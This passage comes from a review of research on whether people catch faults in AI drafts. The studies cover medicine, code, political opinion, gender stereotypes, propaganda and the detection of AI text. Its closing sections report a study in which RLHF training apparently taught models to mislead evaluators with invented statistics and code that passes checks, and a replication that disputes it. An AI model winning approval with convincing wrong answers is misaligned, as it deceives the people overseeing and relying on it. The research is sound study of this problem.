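The kind of error affected detection more than anything the researchers varied. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented values, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules about which emissions count, although a summary of the rules was at the bottom of every screen. All participants had the independent source in front of them, but they also had to understand it to catch this last kind of error.

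Neither of the other two manipulations had a clear effect. Starting with three right or three wrong statements didn't change how people treated the rest. This is mildly surprising if reviewers learn to trust a machine from its record, though three examples may be too few. The bonus didn't help either, but it was only £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, or 7.5 pence per person on average. Beck and colleagues also think the participants may already have been trying their best.

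### Where a check breaks down

A review can fail because nobody checked or because people checked the wrong thing, and a catch rate of one third doesn't show which happened in the other two thirds. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) traced how reviews fail. The study concerns computer code, which a reviewer can run as well as read, so its figures don't carry over directly to letters.

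The 36 participants asked an AI coding agent to write short Python programs. They could read the code, change it, try it on their own examples or ask the agent questions. Each program had to pass a set of automatic tests before they could hand it in, and the researchers warned them that the tests covered only the basics. Each participant did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly failed the tests in another, and in the third contained a *silent defect*, an error that the tests didn't detect.

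In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Most of the failures came after they had decided to check:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
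|---|---|
| The agent produced code with a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.

People relied on the required tests alone in only six tasks. The largest number of misses came at the next step, where people made a general check, such as asking the agent whether its code was correct, without thinking about what in particular might be wrong. In five tasks, people had evidence of the defect on screen but misread it. An instruction to "review carefully" would have done little to help any of these people, because they believed they had already done so.

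People were also confident in most of the results where they had left a defect, rating their confidence four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 unfixed defects. Time was a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. (In Beck's experiment, by contrast, people spent the same time on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.) When people fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by how much they typed could therefore misjudge which ones were catching defects.

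Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they recognised the defect more often. Practice may account for some of the gain.

The order of tasks hints at how long such alertness lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It fits the idea that people look harder for faults just after seeing one. If one good draft undoes the effect, a reviewer who sees a fault once a month will get almost no benefit.

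### Trials with wrong medical advice

In the trials closest to Biro's experiment, doctors had to reach their own conclusions with AI advice available. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had planted errors in the recommendations that half the doctors received for three of the cases.

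About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three of the flawed recommendations contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

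The course didn't fully protect the doctors from the planted errors, but the trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. The comparison group saw ChatGPT's advice without the planted errors, so the gap between the groups reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice. The trial also can't show how either group would have done without ChatGPT.

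The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

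Experience with the work also helped in other studies. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that training gave marked protection but called for larger studies to confirm it. Even so, the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

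Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study by four of the school's professors. About 100 upper-level law students completed a series of tasks that included synthesising sources, applying them to a client's problem and revising a memo. The study examined how AI affects legal reasoning, not how many invented cases a lawyer would catch.

Doctors have done better at catching some errors that an AI made on its own. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. All of the six doctors except the least experienced removed it. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of an AI's responses. The paper concludes that cardiologists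 identify most such errors and that doctor and AI together make fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any inventions that none of them noticed. Inventions may also be easier to catch than omissions.

### How far the results carry over

If five of 20 doctors catch a fault, chance alone means that the true catch rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. More doctors would narrow that range, but Biro's experiment would still be limited by using only four faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, a difference the researchers hadn't noticed when they piloted the tasks. A catch rate therefore depends as much on which faults are planted as on who looks for them.

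Researchers also plant errors at a high rate, because a study with a realistic rate would take far too long. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts in Biro's experiment, 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's, and half the cases in the Pakistani trial. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested whether making students justify their choices would help, and four of the eight suggestions it gave them were flawed.

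Whether these rates are unnatural depends on what counts as a fault. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found 0.69 errors per draft in AI replies to patients, more than Biro planted, but its errors included a lack of empathy and messages that were too short. *One note in three* (2026) audited a sample of notes that commercial AI software had written from medical consultations and found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of them, depending on how strict the standard was. Dangerous faults are clearly less common, as the 7.1% in Chen's study suggests. The planted rates are probably too high for dangerous faults, and if rare faults are harder to catch, so are the measured catch rates.

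Participants know they are in a study, which can raise or lower the number of errors they catch. One programmer, told after the first round that a program had failed, said it "made me think there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterward. Another felt the tasks were low stakes and put in less effort. A doctor in a simulation has no real patient to harm, but also lacks the memory of the patient that might have exposed the error in a clinic.

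The most serious gap is the lack of an unaided group, because the alternative to reviewing a draft is writing the text alone, and people make mistakes that way too. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that none of their participants read the tables without suggestions. In the emergency department study, auditors found six omissions in the AI drafts, then checked the notes that the six doctors had written by hand for the same cases. Of those 36 notes, 21 left out the same item as the corresponding draft. The researchers take this as a sign that the items weren't critical to safety. Without the handwritten notes, a reader might have attributed all six omissions to the use of AI.

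*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared AI and physician drafts of hospital stay summaries. Junior doctors edited both kinds of draft, and senior doctors rated the results. The AI drafts needed over 20% fewer edits. Once edited, they were more complete than the physicians' summaries and equal in overall quality, but they contained slightly more false statements, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of those false statements were minor.

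## Experiments on bias, opinion and propaganda

Reviewers can check the dose in a drafted letter against the patient's chart, but no record shows whether a paragraph about immigration overstates its author's view or whether a story needs another male detective. They have to judge such drafts by their own opinions and expectations, so the answer depends much more on the reader.

This makes it hard to plant a fault and count how many people remove it. Researchers more often compare the finished texts with texts written without AI, so their experiments include an unaided group, which many of the medical experiments lacked.

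### Paragraphs that people approved as their own

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on three political propositions each, from a pool of 100 that included whether the country should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph. Participants had to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then say whether they would rather use it or their own to explain their view to someone.

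The writers were well placed to review the AI's draft because they had put their opinions into words before seeing it. The draft couldn't anchor them, and they had their own version to compare it with. Yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were tiny. The median similarity between the original and edited paragraphs was 0.96, where 1 means identical. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

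A low editing rate could mean that the drafts were fine rather than that the writers missed problems. To check, the researchers showed the paragraphs, with any edits, to 10,017 other people without mentioning AI. Each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 qualities of the text and its supposed author. The main comparison left out cases where the writer had preferred their own paragraph, because that writer presumably wouldn't have sent the AI's.

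With AI, the same people came across as more extreme in their politics (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (by 7.8), more optimistic (by 9.6) and slightly less angry (by 3.7). Readers found the text clearer and much more informative. They also guessed that the writers were better educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English.

The writers had also answered some of the same questions about themselves, and readers' impressions matched those answers less well when AI had helped. This is evidence against the idea that the AI had only expressed what people really thought but had failed to get across, although that idea would fit the reason many writers gave for preferring the AI.

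An average shift of 4.5 points is small enough that a writer would struggle to see it in a single paragraph. It shows up only across thousands of paragraphs, like the cheerfulness that Robertson and colleagues found in Outlook's suggested replies. Some people's texts changed far more than others'. Writers who seemed unconfident on their own (the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident (the 90th) gained 2.6. Part of that gap may be chance, because a paragraph that happened to get unusually low ratings will tend to score below almost any replacement. But the AI-assisted paragraphs also varied less as a group, so their writers seemed more alike to readers than they actually were.

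The writers didn't want all of these changes. Asked how acceptable each kind would be, they gave clearer writing 81 out of 100 and seeming more politically extreme 35. Writers may not have known that AI has this effect, so Röttger and colleagues ran a second study with 669 new writers. Most had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the draft and again before choosing between the paragraphs. Some read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, some read that it tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds, and some read both.

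None of the pop-up messages reliably changed how often people edited (23% without a pop-up) or how often they preferred the AI's version (58%). Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the preference. But it may explain some of the failure to edit, because a writer who learns that AI paragraphs lean towards extremes on average still doesn't know whether a particular paragraph does, or which word to change.

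A third study, with 769 writers, tried to fix the AI drafts themselves. The distortion was 6.2 points when the AI was instructed to preserve the writer's stance and 7.4 when it wasn't, a gap that could easily be chance. A method called *reranking* did better. The researchers used the ratings from the first study to train one model to predict how extreme a paragraph would seem to readers, and another to predict from a writer's bullet points how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The AI then wrote ten paragraphs, and the system chose the one whose predicted stance best matched the writer's, with a heavier penalty for being too extreme than for being too moderate.

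Reranking cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%. Röttger and colleagues think this is because paragraphs that seem extreme to readers also tend to seem confident and clear, so choosing milder candidates removed some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked.

This is a serious problem for using review as a filter, because the writers more readily approved drafts that misrepresented them more. A company that judged its writing tool by how often people accept its drafts would have a reason to leave the distortion in.

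The distortion also affected readers. In a game with real money, 802 people could entrust up to 20p to the author of a paragraph, and they gave AI-assisted authors about 1.6p more than unaided ones. Among another 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.4 points more than unaided paragraphs did. Both effects were largest where AI had changed readers' impressions most. But those impressions included clarity and informativeness, so part of the effect may just be that better writing is more persuasive.

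The writers had little at stake, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might edit more carefully if their reputations or jobs depended on the text. But these writers were explicitly told to edit until the text was right.

### Stereotypes and what the reviewer expects

A reviewer who shares a stereotype may not see anything wrong with a draft that repeats it. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, tested what people do with suggestions that match or contradict gender stereotypes. Their 414 participants each wrote seven short stories on a smartphone, continuing from openings such as "I went to the doctor yesterday." The keyboard offered 340 of them up to three possible next words, while the other 74 wrote without suggestions.

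The researchers controlled the suggestions for each story. In the doctor story, for example, the keyboard's suggestions favoured a man in one version and a woman in another. The table gives the number of finished stories with a man in the role for each one with a woman.

| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
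| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Suggesting male characters didn't significantly change the stories, though with only 74 people in the unaided group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Suggesting female characters made a clear difference, but women never became the majority of characters, even when every suggestion was for a woman. In the detective story, people were significantly less likely to accept a word that would make the character a woman than one that would make the character a man.

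A filter that works like this can add a slant to drafts that didn't have one. Suppose a tool drafts 100 detective stories, half with a male detective and half with a female one. A reviewer keeps the detective's gender in 90% of the stories about men and 60% of the stories about women, and switches it in the rest. The finished stories have 65 men and 35 women, because 20 of the reviewer's 25 changes replaced a woman with the stereotypical male detective.

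About 26% of American detectives were women in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimate from their own data that if a keyboard suggested a female detective in 26% of detective stories, only about 18% of the finished stories would have one. To reach 26%, the keyboard would have to suggest one 52% of the time. These figures are rough because they assume a straight line between the two extremes that the researchers tested.

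It is debatable how much of this is a fault. A writer isn't wrong to imagine a male detective, and one who already had a man in mind would reject "she" for that reason alone. Baumler and Daumé point out that people disagree about what a fair distribution would be. But the results do show the limits of Google's decision to stop suggesting gendered pronouns. The ban hides the model's assumption about gender, but writers still make their own. In this experiment, writers without suggestions produced more than six male doctors for every female one.

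*Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become stricter when they know that a text comes from AI. In the study, 122 Spanish speakers rated their agreement with 20 biased statements taken from Google's search suggestions, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and 20 well-established facts about gender written by people. In one condition, participants learned beforehand that some of the statements were AI-generated, but not which ones.

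This information didn't change their agreement with the biased statements. The median rating was 3 (neutral) on a five-point scale with or without it. The only sign of extra care was that people took about 0.3 seconds longer to judge the sound statements when they knew that AI might have written some of the material. This delay was statistically significant in only one of two groups.

Participants rated statements rather than editing drafts, so the study doesn't measure how often reviewers catch problems. But a neutral rating is worrying if people, like the interviewees in *Reactive Writers*, keep whatever they don't object to in a draft.

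### Agreeing with one sentence at a time

A slanted assistant can also change which opinion a person argues for. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its text word by word. The researchers had instructed the assistant, without telling the participants, to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions expressed in the replies.

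*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with an AI assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant's position. They were also significantly more likely to say in a survey afterwards that they held that position themselves.

The researchers made the slant strong to see how much influence was possible, and avoided subjects on which people have entrenched views. In early tests, when someone argued firmly for the opposite side, the model began to continue their argument, so the researchers had the system insert a hidden reminder of the assigned position just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such reminder, so it would probably push back less against someone who has already taken a side, and have more influence over someone who hasn't yet written much.

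All of these people could reject any suggestion they disagreed with, and *Reactive Writers* helps explain why that didn't protect them. The researchers interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions, and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment.

The interviewees usually asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, and they rejected ones that seemed too negative or didn't match their experience. But they judged one suggestion at a time and had no control over which ideas the AI suggested.

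Suppose someone thinks that social media keeps families in touch but is also addictive. An assistant with a negative slant suggests sentences about addiction, bullying and loneliness, one after another, and the writer agrees with each and accepts it. They end up with an essay against social media that leaves out the benefit to families, even though they believe every sentence in it. The omission is like that of the hospital letter that doesn't tell the patient not to drive. To notice it, the writer would need to have listed their own points first, but the suggestions tend to arrive before they can. One interviewee was still forming a sentence in their head when the suggestion appeared.

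One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because, "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!"

The session records show the same pattern on a larger scale. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of what people wrote with it. Someone who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it as someone who saw none. Even in the text they typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever they had started. But people were randomly assigned an assistant, and those with the positive one wrote about noticeably different topics from those with the critical one, so the suggestions probably caused a good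 part of the difference.

The interviewees nevertheless felt in control. One said the AI had not influenced them at all, because they had rejected some of its suggestions. Rejecting a few sentences seems to have reassured this person that their review was working, but it could equally have been a sign of how much they were letting the assistant set the subject. Another grew to trust the AI more and, after about four sentences, began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

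Knowing the subject well doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch problems. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half had suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The Indian participants were well placed to review suggestions about their own favourites, but the suggestions still moved them towards American ways of writing, and some described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might.

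The groups were small, with 24 to 36 people in each. Some readers may need a festival explained to them, so no single explanation is necessarily a mistake, but something is lost when many Indian writers produce the same one.

### Rejecting the words and keeping the opinion

A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, covered more divisive questions, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. More than 2,500 people took part, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, and the effect held across political leanings.

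As in Jakesch's experiment, people who saw slanted suggestions reported opinions closer to the AI's. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* adds that this included people who used none of the suggested text.

A catch rate would not reveal this problem. A writer who rejects every suggestion has a perfect record as a reviewer, but if reading the suggestions has changed the writer's mind, the slant can still reach the recipient in the writer's own words. Robertson and colleagues' point that suggestions can do harm just by being seen therefore applies to opinions too. The people who used no suggestions had chosen not to, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affect the size of the shift.

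Writers who reject an AI suggestion can still end up writing about its topic. Two interviewees in *Reactive Writers* disliked a suggestion so much that they wrote an argument against it.

Digital Watch reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people partly persuading themselves, because they write the slanted view as if it were their own. Self-persuasion doesn't easily explain the shift among people who used none of the suggested text, unless the suggestions still shaped what they wrote.

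Warnings didn't help here either. Scientific American quotes Naaman saying that the researchers warned people about the AI's bias before and after the task, and "nothing helped".

Warnings have worked in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a view that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that it was biased towards the opposing party. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images of tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those who had read a warning about errors picked up less of the AI's bias.

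These tasks differ from drafting in ways that might matter. Someone sorting tissue samples can respond to a warning by looking at the sample again. Someone arguing with a chatbot knows that it is trying to change their mind, and learning that it favours the other party gives them a strong reason to resist. A writer who learns that an assistant is slanted can reread the draft, but will probably apply the same test as before and ask whether they agree with each sentence. This explanation is speculative, because the experiments also differ in their subjects, warnings and AI models.

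### Reviewers who want the harm

All of these people would presumably have removed a fault if they had recognised it, but a user who wants to send an insult won't delete it from the draft. None of the experiments in this section offered people slurs or threats, so they don't show how often users would send openly abusive text, carelessly or deliberately. For propaganda, there is evidence of what a willing reviewer contributes.

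In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues started with six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had linked to Iran or Russia. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write three new articles on the subject of each original. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults about the articles' main claims, several of which were false or debatable.

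Of people who hadn't read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read an AI version. A person then reviewed the 18 AI articles and discarded two that didn't make the intended claim. Among readers of the remaining 16, agreement was 45.6%, which was no longer significantly different from agreement among readers of the originals.

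The effect of accepting or rejecting drafts depends on the reviewer's aim. Hospital reviewers who discard the worst drafts make the rest safer, whereas a propagandist discards the drafts that fail to mislead, which makes the average remaining article more harmful.

With better instructions to the model and only the most persuasive of the three articles on each subject, agreement rose to 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. This probably exaggerates what selection can achieve, because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to identify the best articles, and the highest of three scores is usually partly due to luck. A propagandist would have to guess which article would work best or pay for a survey.

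Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence campaign. It mixed invented stories, including one that the Ukrainian president had bought luxury yachts, with ordinary news that made the site look genuine. Until September 2023, its operators copied that news from other sites almost word for word. Then they began using AI to rewrite articles with the slant they wanted.

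The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period, and it covered a wider range of topics. A survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed at the site at the same time, so AI may not account for all of the extra output. The operators also used AI to score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help decide which to rewrite.

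Whoever checked the articles before publication did it poorly, even by the propagandists' own standards, and left the model's notes in a few of them. In one note, the model wrote that the article favoured Republicans and Trump and put Democrats and Biden in a negative light, as instructed. An article from the first day of the change carried a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News. Wack and colleagues used the notes to help confirm that the site was using AI and work out when it had started.

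## Experiments on whether better-written text hides its faults

The notes left in a few of DC Weekly's articles showed that AI had written them, but not that the story about the Ukrainian president's yachts was false. Recognising AI-written text and finding its mistakes are different skills, and someone who has both may still not check the text. People often confuse these skills with each other and with the act of checking, and take a good result for one as a good result for the others.

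### Recognising a machine's writing

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, a 2021 study, people judged whether a person or a model had written a text. They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, its successor. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. In the GPT-3 tests, people answered "human" about two thirds of the time, although the model had written half the texts.

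Some people have since become very good at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by AI. Four of the readers rarely used AI or never used it for writing. They flagged 56.7% of the AI articles but also about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The other five often used AI when writing or editing, and they flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and only about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

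Nobody had trained the experts or told them which answers were right. They knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. The inexperienced readers thought AI made more, and were nearly as confident as the experts (4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39). Five people are too few to show how common the skill is, especially as Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled an early top scorer. The skill can also fail suddenly. One of the five flagged at least 87% of AI articles in each of the first three rounds, then 17% when the researchers switched to a newer model, and none when they told that model to write more like a person.

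In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues studied how people identify AI writing outside the laboratory. They surveyed 74 students in Vermont and collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had used to mark pages as AI-generated. About half of the tags included a reason. Over 90% of the students thought they could at least sometimes recognize AI writing, but some said that AI makes grammatical errors, while others said they recognized its writing by the lack of errors. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional text, while the Wikipedia editors associated it with enthusiastic, promotional text.

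Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting. For example, a student chatting with friends expects opinions, but an encyclopedia editor doesn't. The study didn't check whether any of the identifications were right.

Clues that AI wrote a letter don't matter much to a nurse reviewing the draft, because she already knows, though they matter more to the patient, who may not. They don't help either of them check the facts. Deleting "crucial" makes the letter sound less like AI but doesn't correct a wrong dose. Russell's experts might also be good at finding false statements, since several of them edit for a living or write a lot, but the study didn't test this.

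### What clumsy wording used to reveal

When people write their own letters, they both gather the facts and choose the words. Someone who is tired, rushed or out of their depth will often do both badly, so a garbled sentence is a reason to check the dose next to it. This signal is imperfect, because careful people can write clumsily and con artists can write well, but noticing it takes the reader no extra effort.

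A language model writes smoothly whether or not it has the facts right, so a reviewer who relies on clumsy wording to decide what to check will find almost nothing to check. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites a finding that 44.5% of the references were invented in research proposals that an advanced model drafted without access to the literature. An invented reference can have a plausible title and perfect punctuation, so its appearance gives a reader no reason to look it up.

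Kubsch theorizes that people evaluate what they read in two steps. First, they automatically compare a claim with what they already know. Reading experiments have found that people slow down at claims that contradict their knowledge, even when the task is to ignore the contradiction. Second, they either act on the sense that something is wrong or let it pass. In this theory, confident, fluent prose makes them more likely to let it pass, because people tend to take fluency for competence. A pharmacist might briefly doubt "50 mg" in a letter but read on because the rest is so well written. Kubsch says that nobody has yet tested the second step in cases where AI is confidently wrong.

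The theory suggests that fluent text can hide a fault in two ways. A reader who lacks the relevant knowledge sees no hint of the fault, because clumsy wording would have been her only warning. Someone who has the knowledge notices a hint but dismisses it. Better wording would make both readers more likely to miss the fault, but only the second could catch it just by being more suspicious.

### Whether people look

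People seem to change less in a draft that reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked people with relevant expertise to prepare abstracts of scientific papers for an imaginary conference, with payments designed to encourage effort. Some received an abstract written by a person, and others received an AI version. Those who weren't told the source made fewer edits to the AI versions, often because they found them more readable.

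When the researchers did reveal the source, people edited the AI and human abstracts about equally, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human ones. Learning that AI had written an abstract made little difference to how much they edited it.

Editing less may have been the right decision, because a second group of experts, who also didn't know the source, were about equally likely to accept abstracts of both kinds. Hazra and colleagues measured how much people edited and how often they accepted abstracts, but not how many faults they caught or missed.

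### Wrong answers in place of no answer

A model that can't answer a question sometimes produces gibberish, changes the subject or declines, which are failures a reviewer can easily spot. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*) that newer models had largely replaced these failures with plausible wrong answers.

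The researchers tested 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023, on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", meaning any response that didn't give an answer. Newer models gave more correct answers, but avoidance had almost disappeared by GPT-4, and wrong answers had replaced much of it. Models also weren't reliably more likely to avoid hard questions than easy ones.

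This can lower a reviewer's catch rate even if she is as careful as before. Suppose an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gives no answer to 40 and gets 20 wrong. The reviewer notices every non-answer and half of the wrong answers, so she catches 50 of the 60 faults, or 83%, and ten escape. A newer model gets 60 right, gives no answer to four and gets 36 wrong. She still notices half of the wrong answers, but she now catches only 22 of the 40 faults, or 55%, and 18 escape. The newer model has fewer faults and the reviewer is no worse at her job, yet more faults get through. (These numbers are invented, and a model with a smaller rise in wrong answers would do less harm.)

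Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether models' responses were correct. At nearly every level of difficulty, people accepted wrong answers fairly often. The exceptions were easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. Both are simple to check, and with an anagram anyone can see whether the letters match. People could tell which questions were hard, but still often accepted wrong answers to them.

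The paper's main results group these mistakes by question difficulty rather than model age, so they show that people often miss wrong answers, but not that people miss a larger share when the model is newer. Most participants weren't experts, and the models are now old. The researchers left out models that use outside tools or elaborate reasoning, and noted that these might behave differently.

### Training a model on people's approval

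*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison that Zhou's study lacks. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common way to train models. People rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then makes highly rated responses more likely. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the training may reward answers for sounding right.

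The researchers compared small models before and after this kind of training. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a computer program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own examples. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

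People approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the work was hardly any more accurate. To see whether wrong answers had become harder to spot, the researchers looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They did this because a model that improves will still fail at the hardest questions, and people might miss those errors however the model wrote. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators didn't accept. This is close to a catch rate, although evaluators didn't have to correct the answers.

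| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings specific to the task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Story questions, general ratings of chatbots | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Evaluators missed more errors after training even though they put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and tried slightly more examples.

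Before training, the models' faults were often easy to spot. One model argued for answer A at first and for answer B by the end, and the faulty programs typically failed the first example an evaluator tried. After training, the arguments were consistent and included invented statistics or well-chosen quotations from the story. The faulty programs passed every example that evaluators tried, but they were also more tangled and harder to read. The second result is therefore about programs getting better at passing the checks people usually make, rather than about better writing in the ordinary sense.

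### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but came to dispute it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They report that the training software cut the stories off after a few hundred words, and that in about 87% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the ratings hadn't seen the story at all. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the rating model couldn't recognise it, so training could only teach persuasion.

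They repeated the training for one of the three comparisons, the one with general ratings, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original problem of ratings rising without accuracy went away. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as ratings rose.

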